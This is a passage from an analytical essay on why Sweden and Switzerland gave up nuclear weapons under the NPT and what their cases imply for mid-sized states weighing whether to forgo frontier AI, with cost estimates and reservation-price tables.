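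American missile sales are harder to classify. The United States eventually let Sweden buy and manufacture American missile systems. Jonter thinks this dependence gave American leaders leverage when they urged Sweden not to build a bomb. But he mentions no agreement that tied the missiles to a renunciation, and military cooperation grew in the late 1950s, when Sweden was still publicly keeping its options open. The missiles look like a benefit Sweden already had, with an unspoken threat that the United States could stop supplying them. The secret American decision of 1960 to help Sweden also can't have been a payment if nobody told the Swedish government about it.

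Sweden publicly asked the nuclear powers for concessions in return for renouncing nuclear weapons. Alva Myrdal, its chief disarmament negotiator, complained in 1965 that a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons would restrict only the states that had none. She proposed combining it with a ban on all nuclear tests and an end to the production of bomb material, so that the nuclear powers would give something up too. Myrdal and the foreign minister, Torsten Nilsson, argued that Sweden might be forced to acquire nuclear weapons if those powers refused to commit to disarmament. Jonter gives this account in his chapter of Lottaz and Iwama, *Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime*.

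The United States and the Soviet Union rejected Myrdal's package but accepted Article VI of the NPT, which Sweden and Mexico had pushed for. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline and no number of weapons to destroy. Nilsson said this achieved a balance. In December 1969, some Liberals and Conservatives in the Swedish parliament wanted Sweden to leave the treaty if the nuclear powers did not make their aims clearer by the first review conference, five years after the treaty came into force. Parliament voted this down.

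Article VI comes closest to compensation, because Sweden asked for it in return for its signature. But it was weak compensation, since once the text was final, Sweden would have benefited from any disarmament that followed whether or not it signed. Sweden had also shown that it would accept less than it had asked for. In May 1968, before the treaty opened for signature, the government had told parliament that nuclear weapons were not in the country's interest.

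Still, the negotiations show that an option can be useful to a government that does not want to exercise it. Erlander had privately decided against a bomb, but his negotiators could keep pointing out that Sweden could build one. If the option had been plainly worthless, the nuclear powers would have had less reason to listen.

### What Switzerland asked for

According to Stussi-Lauterburg, Nello Celio, the military minister who had kept the nuclear staff so small, thought it would be wrong to sign the NPT without something in return. He was sceptical about the bomb, but he could still object to giving up the option for nothing. In August 1968, soon after moving to the finance ministry, Celio said he hoped Switzerland would show courage and agree to the treaty despite some concerns.

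The government set out its own conditions in a diplomatic note in late 1967. Benno Zogg, who wrote the Swiss chapter in Lottaz and Iwama, lists them:

- The United States and the Soviet Union should limit their arms race.
- They should guarantee never to attack states without nuclear weapons with nuclear arms.
- Enough other states should join.

Switzerland was not a member of the United Nations and took no part in the negotiations, so Sweden passed on Switzerland's points. They arrived too late to have much influence. The finished treaty contained Article VI but no guarantee against nuclear attack. Switzerland could enforce only the third condition by itself, and it did so by waiting to ratify until many other states had.

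Neutrality made it awkward to compensate a state for renouncing nuclear weapons. The Austrian writer Huemer (1967), in *Zur Strategie der Kriegsverhinderung*, complained that the planned treaty required a sacrifice from small states and offered no equivalent from large ones. He did not think a promise of nuclear protection would solve the problem, because a neutral state that accepted one would in effect be joining an alliance, and he doubted that Britain, for example, would risk nuclear war for Switzerland or Austria. If he was right, the nuclear powers could not have compensated Switzerland with a guarantee, so the lack of one is poor evidence that the Swiss wanted nothing in return.

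Switzerland signed a civilian nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in June 1956, thirteen years before it signed the NPT. This makes it harder to see such cooperation as payment for renouncing nuclear weapons, even though Article IV of the treaty promises members access to peaceful nuclear technology. Tudda's *Reconciling Neutrality and Reality* describes the 1965 talks to renew the agreement. Jean-Jacques Rollard, the Swiss scientific attaché in Washington, wanted access to nuclear material for 30 years. Charles Thomas of the State Department first said that the United States could not reserve enrichment capacity so far ahead without definite projects, but in July he recommended the 30-year term.

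The Americans required inspections and a promise of peaceful use, but they did not require Switzerland to renounce the bomb. Seven months before Thomas made his recommendation, Soviet diplomats had told the Americans that Switzerland might turn peaceful technology into weapons. In 1965, Switzerland could therefore get the benefit of American nuclear cooperation without giving up its option to build a bomb.

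Other suppliers were already less generous. That same year Canada gave up a uranium contract and France broke off talks about another, because they wanted the Swiss government to declare that the uranium was for civilian use only. By the time parliament considered ratifying the treaty, refusing it had become risky. Foreign minister Pierre Graber explained the risks to a parliamentary committee in November 1976, in a speech published as Graber (2022), *Exposé des Vorstehers des Politischen Departements, P. Graber*.

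Graber said that no country could replace Switzerland's usual suppliers within ten years. South Africa could sell it uranium, but not enriched uranium. Canada refused to give Switzerland its best trading terms until it ratified the NPT, and the United States was about to renegotiate all its agreements. The main exporters of nuclear technology had begun to treat NPT members as privileged partners and to impose much stricter controls on everyone else. Graber also pointed to a speech by President Ford a few days earlier, which suggested that sanctions could extend beyond nuclear energy.

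Graber described the treaty as an exchange in which Switzerland would accept a lasting inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states and "keep" its access to civilian technology. Switzerland already had that access, so exporters were making an existing benefit conditional, which was closer to a threat than to a payment. Canada's refusal was a fact, though Graber also had reason to make the danger sound serious, because he wanted a doubtful committee to approve the treaty.

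### Signing beside West Germany

On 13 October 1969 the British foreign secretary, Michael Stewart, said that six European countries had not signed the NPT: Albania, France, Portugal, Spain, Switzerland and West Germany (Hansard 1969). Switzerland signed on 27 November and West Germany the next day.

The timing was probably no coincidence. A West German bomb could most easily have revived Swiss interest in nuclear weapons, so Switzerland had good reason not to commit itself until it knew what West Germany would do. But it did not want to look as if it was waiting. In June 1968 the Swiss ambassador in Moscow had warned that Switzerland might appear to be helping West Germany to delay. By signing one day earlier, Switzerland could avoid that impression and still be almost certain that West Germany would follow.

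When West Germany signed the NPT in Washington, Secretary of State William Rogers publicly reaffirmed the American security guarantee, according to the State Department's *FRG and Swiss NPT Signatures* (1969). The State Department also stated that the country was protected as a full and equal member of NATO. West Germany already had this protection, but breaking a new public promise would have been embarrassing. Switzerland belonged to no alliance that could offer it the same protection. It gained West Germany's signature, which may have been worth more to the Swiss than an American promise.

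### A state that was openly compensated

Ukraine was openly paid for its renunciation in 1994. The Soviet Union's breakup had left about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads in Ukraine, although Moscow kept control over their use. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send them to Russia for dismantling. Russia promised fuel for Ukrainian power stations in return for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States promised at least 175 million dollars in aid for dismantling. That December, both countries and Britain signed assurances that they would respect Ukraine's borders. Russia broke its assurance when it seized Crimea in 2014, but in 1994 the parties had written down what each would give and get. Nobody has found a document of this kind for Sweden or Switzerland, which also had less to trade because they were giving up plans rather than warheads.

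### From an unpaid promise to a worthless option

The argument that the Swedish and Swiss options were worthless has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Officials knew what a bomb would cost.
2. They were free to build one or not.
3. Nobody paid them to give it up.
4. Therefore the option was worth nothing to them.

After seventeen years of studies, Swedish officials knew roughly what a bomb would cost. Swiss officials knew less, because their estimate depended on unproven centrifuges. But the conclusion also requires officials to have known what a bomb was worth, and neither country's planners put a figure on that. Cole fairly describes Swedish policymakers as having concluded that the costs outweighed the potential benefits, but this does not mean that anyone had calculated both.

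In Switzerland, the people who had studied the weapons most closely did not make the decision to give them up. The historian Peter Hug argued in 1987 that military interests had driven the Swiss project. Dominique Metzler largely confirmed this in 1995 from government files up to 1963, according to the research survey in Jonter and Rosengren (2013), *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War*. The foreign ministry and the energy department, which led the move towards the treaty, cared more about diplomacy and fuel supply. They may have been right to give up the option, but their decision is weak evidence of its military value.

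Historians disagree more about whether the two governments chose freely. In the same volume, Jonter proposes that both made a fateful choice when they tied the bomb to civilian nuclear energy. This made the work slow and complicated, which gave opponents time to organise. It also made both countries dependent on American technology, which let the United States steer them away from weapons. The slow pace is compatible with a free choice, because voters and politicians used the time to make up their minds. Dependence on the United States is evidence against one, because the more a government feared losing American fuel and missiles, the less we can infer about the bomb's value from its renunciation.

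Cole puts more weight on Swedish politics and strategy. He says Sweden's leaders held back because they feared political damage at home and thought a bomb would make their country a target. He also reports a Soviet warning that there was no such thing as a "neutral" nuclear deterrent. Wilhelm Agrell's explanation, that the air force turned against the bomb to protect its squadrons, is also domestic. If Cole and Agrell are right, Sweden chose fairly freely, but its decision partly reflected the bomb's value to a party or a military service. The air force could sensibly have preferred more aircraft even if a bomb would have made Sweden safer.

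The political scientist Maria Rost Rublee offers a useful way to sort these motives. She distinguishes three ways in which a state can come to follow a norm against nuclear weapons:

- Persuasion: its leaders come to believe that the weapons would make the country less safe.
- Social conformity: they want the weapons as much as before, but give them up because having them has become too costly.
- Identification: they follow the example of states they admire and want to resemble.

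Only persuasion implies that the leaders had stopped valuing the bomb. Erlander and Myrdal both fit this description. In December 1969 Myrdal told parliament that a country in Sweden's position could no longer regard nuclear weapons as "positively valuable". She was asking members to ratify the treaty, so she had a reason to play down what Sweden was giving up. But Erlander had told his foreign minister much the same in private eight years earlier, when he was not seeking support for a treaty.

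The Swiss motives were more mixed. Willy Spühler, Graber's predecessor as foreign minister, seems to have been persuaded, since he said in 1967 that nuclear weapons were so destructive that they were useless even in a local war. Two years later he appealed to identification when he told parliamentarians that Sweden had called signing the treaty the "duty of a neutral". Graber's speech of 1976 is a clear case of social conformity. He told the committee that its discussion of a possible Swiss bomb was a distraction from whether ratification served the country's interest, and he addressed that question by discussing fuel, trade and sanctions. A minister who believed that a bomb would be very useful could have given the same speech.

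The third premise, that the renunciations were unpaid, is true only in the sense that neither state negotiated a payment. Both got something in return, because the NPT limited their neighbours as well as themselves. Switzerland in particular made its own restraint conditional on that of others.

### Giving up an option in pieces

Much of the record looks more like drift than the deliberate decision assumed so far. In *Diplomatische Dokumente*, the official Swiss papers, the editors at Diplomatic Documents of Switzerland write that the government gave up the idea of nuclear weapons between 1967 and 1969, "wenn auch zögerlich" (if hesitantly). In May 1967 three Swiss ministries set up a working group on the NPT. They took three months to agree on its members, and it met only twice before the country signed the treaty. The historian Reto Wollenmann traces the Swiss path from nuclear option to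 treaty from 1958 to 1969 and describes no single dramatic decision.

Sweden gave up its nuclear option in stages. In August 1963 the government decided to join a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. General Almgren, who spoke for the military leadership, told a parliamentary committee that Sweden should not sign if it wanted real freedom of action. Even the new Conservative leader, Gunnar Heckscher, supported signing, and some Conservatives reasoned that Sweden could still build a bomb later. The government then refused to pay for nuclear readiness in 1966, declared in 1968 that a bomb was against Swedish interests, and ratified the NPT in 1970.

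A government may give up an option step by step that it would have refused to give up all at once. Each step seems a small loss because the previous ones have already made a bomb less likely. By 1968 the Swedish option was worth much less than it had been in 1958, partly because nobody had spent the money to maintain it. Counting only what Sweden gave up by signing therefore understates what it gave up over the decade.

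Swiss ratification of the NPT was deliberate, however. The government examined the treaty carefully again in 1974 and 1976, and both houses of parliament debated it before voting to ratify. Metzler dates the end of efforts by supporters of a Swiss bomb to the signature in 1969, which suggests that they thought they were losing something of value.

Sweden and Switzerland gave up the right to build nuclear weapons only for as long as they remained members of the NPT, and both kept their engineers. Article X of the treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. The Swedish defence bill of 1968 said that the question of acquiring nuclear weapons could look different if they became a normal part of small states' forces. Cole calls the Swedish decision a moratorium, because the country could still build a bomb.

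### The reservation price

In economics, a person's reservation price for something they own is the smallest payment that would leave them no worse off for giving it up. This can differ from the price they actually get. Someone who would gladly give away a sofa may still accept 100 francs for it, so a payment does not prove that the seller needed one. Ukraine's compensation is therefore not an exact measure of its reservation price. An unpaid renunciation is more informative, because it at least suggests that the state needed no further payment in the circumstances in which it signed.

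In the worked example, the bomb would be worth 4,000 million kronor under threat, and the state's reservation price is 360 million, the average value of waiting.

Now suppose outside protection improves, so the bomb would add less to the country's safety. Under threat it would be worth only 2,200 million, the value at which readiness breaks even. The reservation price is then zero, and the state should be willing to sign without payment.

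In this case, the bomb's value in a crisis has fallen by 45 per cent to 2,200 million kronor, which is still more than it cost to build, but the option has lost all its value. A fairly modest change in how safe a government feels can therefore turn a state that would demand a large payment into one that would sign for nothing.

A state's reservation price can also be zero without outside protection. Suppose the option is still worth 360 million, but a grave threat would cost a state without a bomb 6,000 million. If signing the treaty leads its neighbours to sign too, and this cuts the chance of such a threat from 20 to 14 per cent, the state gains 360 million from the treaty. Or suppose foreign suppliers will cut off fuel worth 360 million to the state unless it signs. In both cases the state needs no payment, although it is giving up something valuable.

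| Situation | Value given up by signing | Gained, or loss avoided, by signing | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 360 | 0 | 360 |
| The state can leave the treaty and still build in time for half of all threats | 205 | 0 | 205 |
| Outside protection lowers the bomb's worth under threat to 2,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbours also sign, and a grave threat becomes less likely | 360 | 360 | 0 |
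| Suppliers would otherwise cut off fuel | 360 | 360 | 0 |

*All values in millions of kronor.*

The second row covers a state that keeps the ability to build weapons. If it can maintain that ability while in the treaty and leave in time to meet half of all grave threats, the option is worth 155 million. The state gives up only the remaining 205 million, so it should ask for less in return than a state whose promise is permanent.

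The fact that a state signed without payment does not show which of the last three rows applies. Sweden seems closest to the row about outside protection, because its officers had come to expect Western help and its prime minister doubted that a bomb would do much good. In 1969 Switzerland fit the row about its neighbours, and by 1977 it fit the row about fuel. These are judgements based on the historical record.

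Erlander's reservation price may even have been negative. He thought a bomb would make Sweden less safe, and a later government could have disagreed and built one. The treaty made that harder, so he had a reason to sign even if Sweden lost something by signing. Torsten Rapp, who had kept asking for money to preserve the option, would presumably have set a much higher price. When leaders disagree like this, an unpaid renunciation reveals the price of those with the power to decide, not an average that includes the people they overruled.

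The compensation a state would want for renouncing the bomb can also change a good deal over time. In 1957 slightly more Swedes wanted a national bomb than opposed one. Ten years later, Myrdal told parliament, 19 per cent were in favour and 73 per cent against. Had the United States tried to secure a Swedish renunciation in 1957, it might have had to offer a lot for something it got for nothing eleven years later. But it could not have known that, and a government that waits for the other side to want less risks that side building the bomb in the meantime.

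By the time Sweden and Switzerland joined the NPT, neither government needed to negotiate any benefit beyond the protection it expected, the promises of other states and the trade it hoped to keep. This is good evidence that their leaders did not value the nuclear option highly. It does not prove that a bomb would have had no military value, or that either state would have signed on the same terms if West Germany had refused.

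### Payments in other countries

Sweden and Switzerland may be unusual. The political scientist Rupal Mehta argues in *Delaying Doomsday* (2020) that states that have begun work towards nuclear weapons are most likely to stop when the United States combines rewards with the threat of force. Neither country fits this well, because nobody seems to have threatened to attack them over their nuclear plans, and the rewards were mostly things they already had.

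Comparing states that received rewards with states that received none can mislead. Governments have little reason to reward a state that seems likely to stop anyway, so rewards tend to go to the hard cases, and a simple count could make them look useless even if they work. By 1968 Sweden's government did not badly want a bomb, so its renunciation is a poor guide to what it would take to stop a government that does.

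## What the two cases imply for states asked to forgo frontier AI

Researchers who write about governing AI often turn to nuclear history, though mostly to arms races and superpower treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from that history and sorts them into four groups: the early years of a new technology, international security, international agreements, and domestic safety rules. None of the groups is devoted to states that could have built a bomb but chose not to, though these states are the closest precedent for a country of Sweden's or Switzerland's size that is asked to forgo frontier AI.

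### Lessons from abandoned programmes

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the researcher Matthijs Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Maas thinks people underestimate how often this happens because they remember the weapons that exist and forget those that nobody built. They may also assume that states gave up only because the weapon was never feasible, but Sweden's planners believed they could afford a hundred weapons and start production in under six years.

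Maas does not predict that AI will go the same way. Restraint was easier in the past when development was long and yielded nothing profitable before the finished product, when one institution controlled the work, and when the public disliked the technology. By 1965 these conditions all largely held for the Swedish bomb. Maas considers them weaker or absent for AI, whose developers can sell each model while they work on the next. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of restraint but says many still need proper investigation.

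Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued more broadly that people can try not to build a machine that might be catastrophic, at least while they are unsure how dangerous it is. Matuschak, in notes on the essay, lists nuclear energy, medical research and geoengineering among the valuable technologies that safety concerns have slowed. They show more than the bomb does about whether a society will give up something profitable. But most countries that regulate medical research still do a great deal of it, so the examples are stronger evidence that societies will delay a technology than that they will give it up.

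Recent treaty proposals call for more than delay. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the signatories would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but would also expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially for a long time. Swedish and Swiss ministers did not have to give up a comparable prospect of growth when they abandoned nuclear weapons.

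Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three things the leading states could offer in return: computing power and other resources for developing AI, access to finished models, and money. If the promise to share these is credible, a state may gain more by cutting its own AI investment and taking its share than by joining a risky race. They compare this with Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. They also warn that the leading states could break their promises and leave a country that had planned on the benefits more vulnerable than before.

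A threat could accompany the offer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposed organisation that would certify states' compliance with common standards. To be certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Switzerland faced much the same pressure in 1976, when exporters of nuclear technology began to favour NPT members.

### What it costs to reach the frontier

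As with Sweden's bomb, the price of frontier AI depends on what one counts. The narrowest figure covers a training run, the long computation that produces a finished model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses data from the research group Epoch AI, puts the cost of the most expensive run up to July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars. That is about ten times the cost in 2023.

A state that budgeted only for a frontier model's final training run would underestimate the cost, as would a state that budgeted for a bomb but not the reactor. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on computing for research and development in 2024, and that about a tenth of this went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and other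 research.

The computers also need a data centre. A typical one-gigawatt site costs 38 billion dollars to build and 0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. One such site would roughly match the world's largest in November, which Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts at 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

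If the computers last five years, the data centre would cost Sweden 8.5 billion dollars a year. Corporal Frisk's figures imply a Swedish defence budget of about 29 billion dollars at 3.5 per cent of national income, so it would cost 29 per cent as much as defence. It would take about 1 per cent of national income, compared with 0.14 per cent for the bomb programme of 1965.

Even the European Union is planning on a modest scale. In November 2026 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about 30 billion euros (35 billion dollars), Xinhua reported. That is slightly less than the price of a single one-gigawatt site. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate would spend more in a year than the planned cost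 of all seven gigafactories.

### What Switzerland and Sweden buy instead

Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released a public language model, Apertus, in September 2025. Anyone can download it and inspect how it was made. The larger version has 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text).

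Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so Apertus needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip speed, efficiency and rental prices, that would cost roughly 8 to 35 million dollars, excluding staff and experiments. The most expensive training runs cost at least several times as much. Apertus is more like the Diorit research reactor than a weapons programme, because it gives Switzerland people who know how to train a large model at a small fraction of the price of competing with the leaders.

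Sweden has concentrated more on using AI. In November 2024 a government-appointed AI Commission proposed measures costing about 12.5 billion kronor (roughly 1.25 billion dollars) over five years. That would pay for about 3 per cent of a one-gigawatt data centre. Swedish companies build on foreign models. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) cites one of these companies, Lovable, as a successful business that depends on American frontier AI.

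No government appears to have published a study of frontier AI comparable to the Nuclear Device Group's 1962 report, which estimated the cost of a complete programme and compared it with the budget. The European Commission has a target of 422 billion euros over ten years for chips, data centres, cloud computing, AI and open-source software, but it has not confirmed where the money will come from (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Governments may well have done such studies in private, since the Swedish and Swiss ones stayed secret for decades.

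### What the money would be taken from

The Swedish bomb would have competed with fighters and tanks for a defence budget that the parties had already agreed. Frontier AI has no such budget and is funded mostly by private companies. Epoch AI puts worldwide capital spending on AI at close to 1 trillion dollars a year. Renouncing a bomb saved a government its own money, but renouncing frontier AI may also turn away investors who would have paid for it.

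This matters less in countries with few such investors. Mistral, the French company that comes closest to being a European contender, was reportedly trying to raise 3.5 billion dollars in June 2026. Even if it spent all of that on research computing, it would spend less than OpenAI did in 2024. A mid-sized state that wanted to reach the frontier would probably have to provide much of the money itself.

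Electricity may be harder to find than money. Switzerland uses about 6.5 gigawatts on average, so a one-gigawatt site running at full power would add about 15 per cent to demand. Specialists are scarce too, as they were in 1953, when reviewers worried about Eklund's bomb study. An older study by Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing the models it examined.

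Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, has asked what else the money could buy, as Sweden's air force did in 1961. She told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller, more efficient models. She doubts that a race to catch up with American systems is worth the cost if they are only a few percentage points better.

### Relying on other countries' models

Sweden could give up the bomb more easily because its officers expected American help in a war. A state without its own frontier models relies on companies that sell access to theirs, and on the governments that regulate those companies. In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly it could interrupt that access.

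An executive order of 2 June said it did not create mandatory licensing for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took them offline. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing that no law authorizes. Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

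Some European politicians saw the episode as proof that Washington had a "kill switch". IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* disputes this, attributing the distinction between Americans and foreigners to the wording of the export law and noting that users in the United States lost the models too. That makes it less likely that Washington was deliberately putting pressure on Europe, but a hospital in Stockholm would have lost its access whatever the intent.

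The immediate damage was probably small. AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Fable and remained available, and that open models, which anyone can download and run, were only months behind. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* adds that Chinese models, which American export controls cannot restrict, reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. Cyber defence was an exception, as Europe had already waited about two months longer than selected American organisations for access to Mythos, which can find weaknesses in software before attackers do.

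AI Frontiers compares access to American AI with the nuclear umbrella. In both cases the weaker country relies mostly on the stronger one's interests. American companies want foreign customers, and an industry source told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that fear of a cut-off would make those customers harder to win. Lawfare reported that Washington wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American industry.

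But a state that buys access to a foreign model can prepare for losing it in ways that Sweden could not prepare for losing American protection. It can buy from several companies and keep a copy of an open model, which will go on working whatever the supplier decides. The copy will become outdated, and running it takes chips that may also come from abroad, but it is still more dependable than a secret American promise of protection.

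Access could become less reliable as the models become more powerful. *Dependence Day?*, by the French advisory council Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, warns that AI may change from a cheap commodity into a scarce resource controlled by a few. The American rules for releasing frontier models were still secret in October 2026, and Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether they prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

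A joint project would give allies a firmer claim, much as NATO membership gave Norway and Denmark a say that Sweden lacked. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a US-led project in which members would share costs and resources, but the United States would risk deadlock or being outvoted. The Americans would presumably resist that risk most, but the power to block or outvote them would make the project worth more to a small state than an ordinary subscription.

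### Whether a state that stops can catch up

A Swedish bomb in 1972 would have sunk an invasion fleet whether or not France had better ones. A frontier model is at the frontier only relative to its rivals, so the ability to build one loses value faster than the ability to build a bomb. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued for five years, the record would grow 64-fold, and a state that matched today's record and then stopped building would have less than 2 per cent of the leader's capacity.

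Companies behind the frontier can save money by copying what works. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing in about a year, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. Anthropic says MiniMax also extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Denain and Wu expected such companies to need fewer experiments and so put a larger share of their spending into final training runs. The share was 23 per cent at MiniMax, 12 per cent at Z.ai and 10 per cent at OpenAI, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

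A country can learn from a rival's model only if it has access to it. If losing that access made the country want its own model, it would also make that model harder to build. China has stayed close behind the United States, by about seven months according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, but it has far more engineers and money than Sweden or Switzerland.

How much this matters depends on what the state wants. Today's AI capabilities will probably become cheaper to reproduce as chips and methods improve, so a state that would be content with them loses little by waiting. Matching the leaders will cost more every year unless an agreement also restrains them.

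### What frontier AI could earn

A bomb would have brought in no revenue. Its supporters could promise at most that some of the plants would also serve the power industry. Frontier AI, by contrast, already brings in a great deal of money. In May 2026 Epoch AI put revenue per employee at about 14 million dollars for Anthropic and 6.5 million for OpenAI, more than at any other technology company among the world's 2,000 largest listed firms.

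AI revenue goes mainly to the market leaders. Epoch AI found in October that China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, although their models are not far behind. A newcomer in a mid-sized country would probably do no better. High revenue also doesn't guarantee a profit. In June, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations.

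Most of the economic gain from AI may come from using it, which a country can do without building its own models. Factories and hospitals can become more productive with foreign models, just as Sweden could use foreign reactor fuel. AI Frontiers argues that most tasks in the European economy do not yet need the most capable models, though it predicts that long exclusion from the frontier would hurt European industry. A state that does not build its own models therefore gives up the developers' profits and some security of supply. It would give up much more under a treaty that stopped everyone from developing better models, because then nobody could use them.

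### How far the nuclear cases carry over

Judging by the Swedish and Swiss records, many states would arguably lose little by forgoing frontier AI, and most of them are already declining to pay for it. Sweden refused to spend 50 million kronor to keep the option of building a bomb, and the sums that European governments now plan to spend on AI are similarly small compared with the cost of competing. Switzerland signed the NPT once it was confident that West Germany would sign too. A government that trusted its suppliers and expected its rivals to hold back would have little reason to spend 1 per cent of national income on a programme that might never catch up. Switzerland, for example, could keep Apertus and its AI industry, much as Sweden kept its reactors.

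The argument depends on trust that may be hard to establish. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that a national project could hide the start of a training run more easily than a joint project could. Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported by Hatz, argue that the NPT became possible only once both superpowers could destroy each other and saw a shared interest in keeping the bomb from others. They see no comparable understanding on AI yet.

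Others would say that we can learn very little from the nuclear cases, because the bomb was a single weapon and AI is useful almost everywhere. FOA had no shareholders, while executives at AI companies hold much of their wealth in company stock. The NPT could forbid bombs and still let states keep power stations, but the same model that writes a company's software may also find weaknesses in an enemy's software. Sweden's planners also had seventeen years to study a weapon whose effects they understood fairly well, whereas nobody yet knows what frontier AI will be worth in ten years. That uncertainty makes it more valuable for states to keep the right to decide later.

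The states also differ in capability. Sweden could probably have built a bomb, so its refusal is some evidence of how much it wanted one. If a country has no realistic way to reach the AI frontier, its promise to stay away may be easy to make because it has nothing to give up. Hatz replies to critics of the nuclear analogy that a precedent can be useful even when it doesn't fit, since it helps to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

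The argument that a state would lose little by forgoing frontier AI seems stronger for a mid-sized state that would promise only not to build its own frontier models and could still use those built by others. The Swedish and Swiss cases seem to offer little guidance for the United States or China, or for a treaty that would stop progress everywhere, because the differences in civilian value look too large.

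### A reservation price for a mid-sized state

A state with a national income of 800 billion dollars a year, roughly Sweden's, can pay a little to stay ready to build its own frontier AI capacity. It would then build that capacity only if foreign suppliers cut it off permanently.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One-gigawatt data centre and five years of operation | $42.5 billion | Sourced from Epoch AI |
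| Staff for five years | $7.5 billion | Assumed |
| Staying ready for five years | $1.1 billion | Five times Z.ai's yearly figure, from Denain and Wu; assumed to be enough |
| Chance of a lasting cut-off | 10% | Assumed |
| Loss from a cut-off without its own models | $80 billion | Assumed, at 2% of national income a year for five years |
| Earnings from its own models if access continues | $30 billion | Assumed |

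Building costs 50 billion dollars in all, so the state will not build while its access continues. If it keeps the option to build, it pays 1.1 billion to stay ready and has a one-in-ten chance of having to spend the 50 billion, for an expected cost of 6.1 billion. If it renounces the option, it has a one-in-ten chance of losing 80 billion, for an expected cost of 8 billion. Its reservation price, the least it would accept to renounce, is therefore 1.9 billion dollars, about 0.24 per cent of one year's national income.

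| Change to the example | Reservation price (billion dollars) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 |
| The chance of a cut-off is only 3%, whether or not the state signs | 0 |
| Open models reduce the loss from a cut-off to $50 billion | 0 |
| Signing reduces the chance of a cut-off to 7% | 0 |
| Signing raises the chance of a cut-off to 15% | 5.9 |
| The state could build in time for only half of all cut-offs | 0.4 |
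| Its own models would earn $60 billion while access continued | 12 |

The payment a state would need depends heavily on how much it can trust its supplier. An agreement that made access a little safer would need no payment, while one that made the state more dependent on an unreliable supplier would triple the price. Restraint by rivals also lowers the price. If the agreement reduced the chance of an AI disaster costing the state $400 billion by half a percentage point, that reduction would be worth $2 billion, and the state in the original example should sign without payment.

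Expected earnings don't affect the price until they reach about 49 billion dollars over five years, nearly the full cost of building. Above that, each extra billion adds about 0.9 billion to the price, because the state would then want to build even if its access were secure. Few mid-sized states could expect their first frontier developer to earn almost 10 billion dollars a year. The price would be much higher for a state that already had a company like Anthropic.
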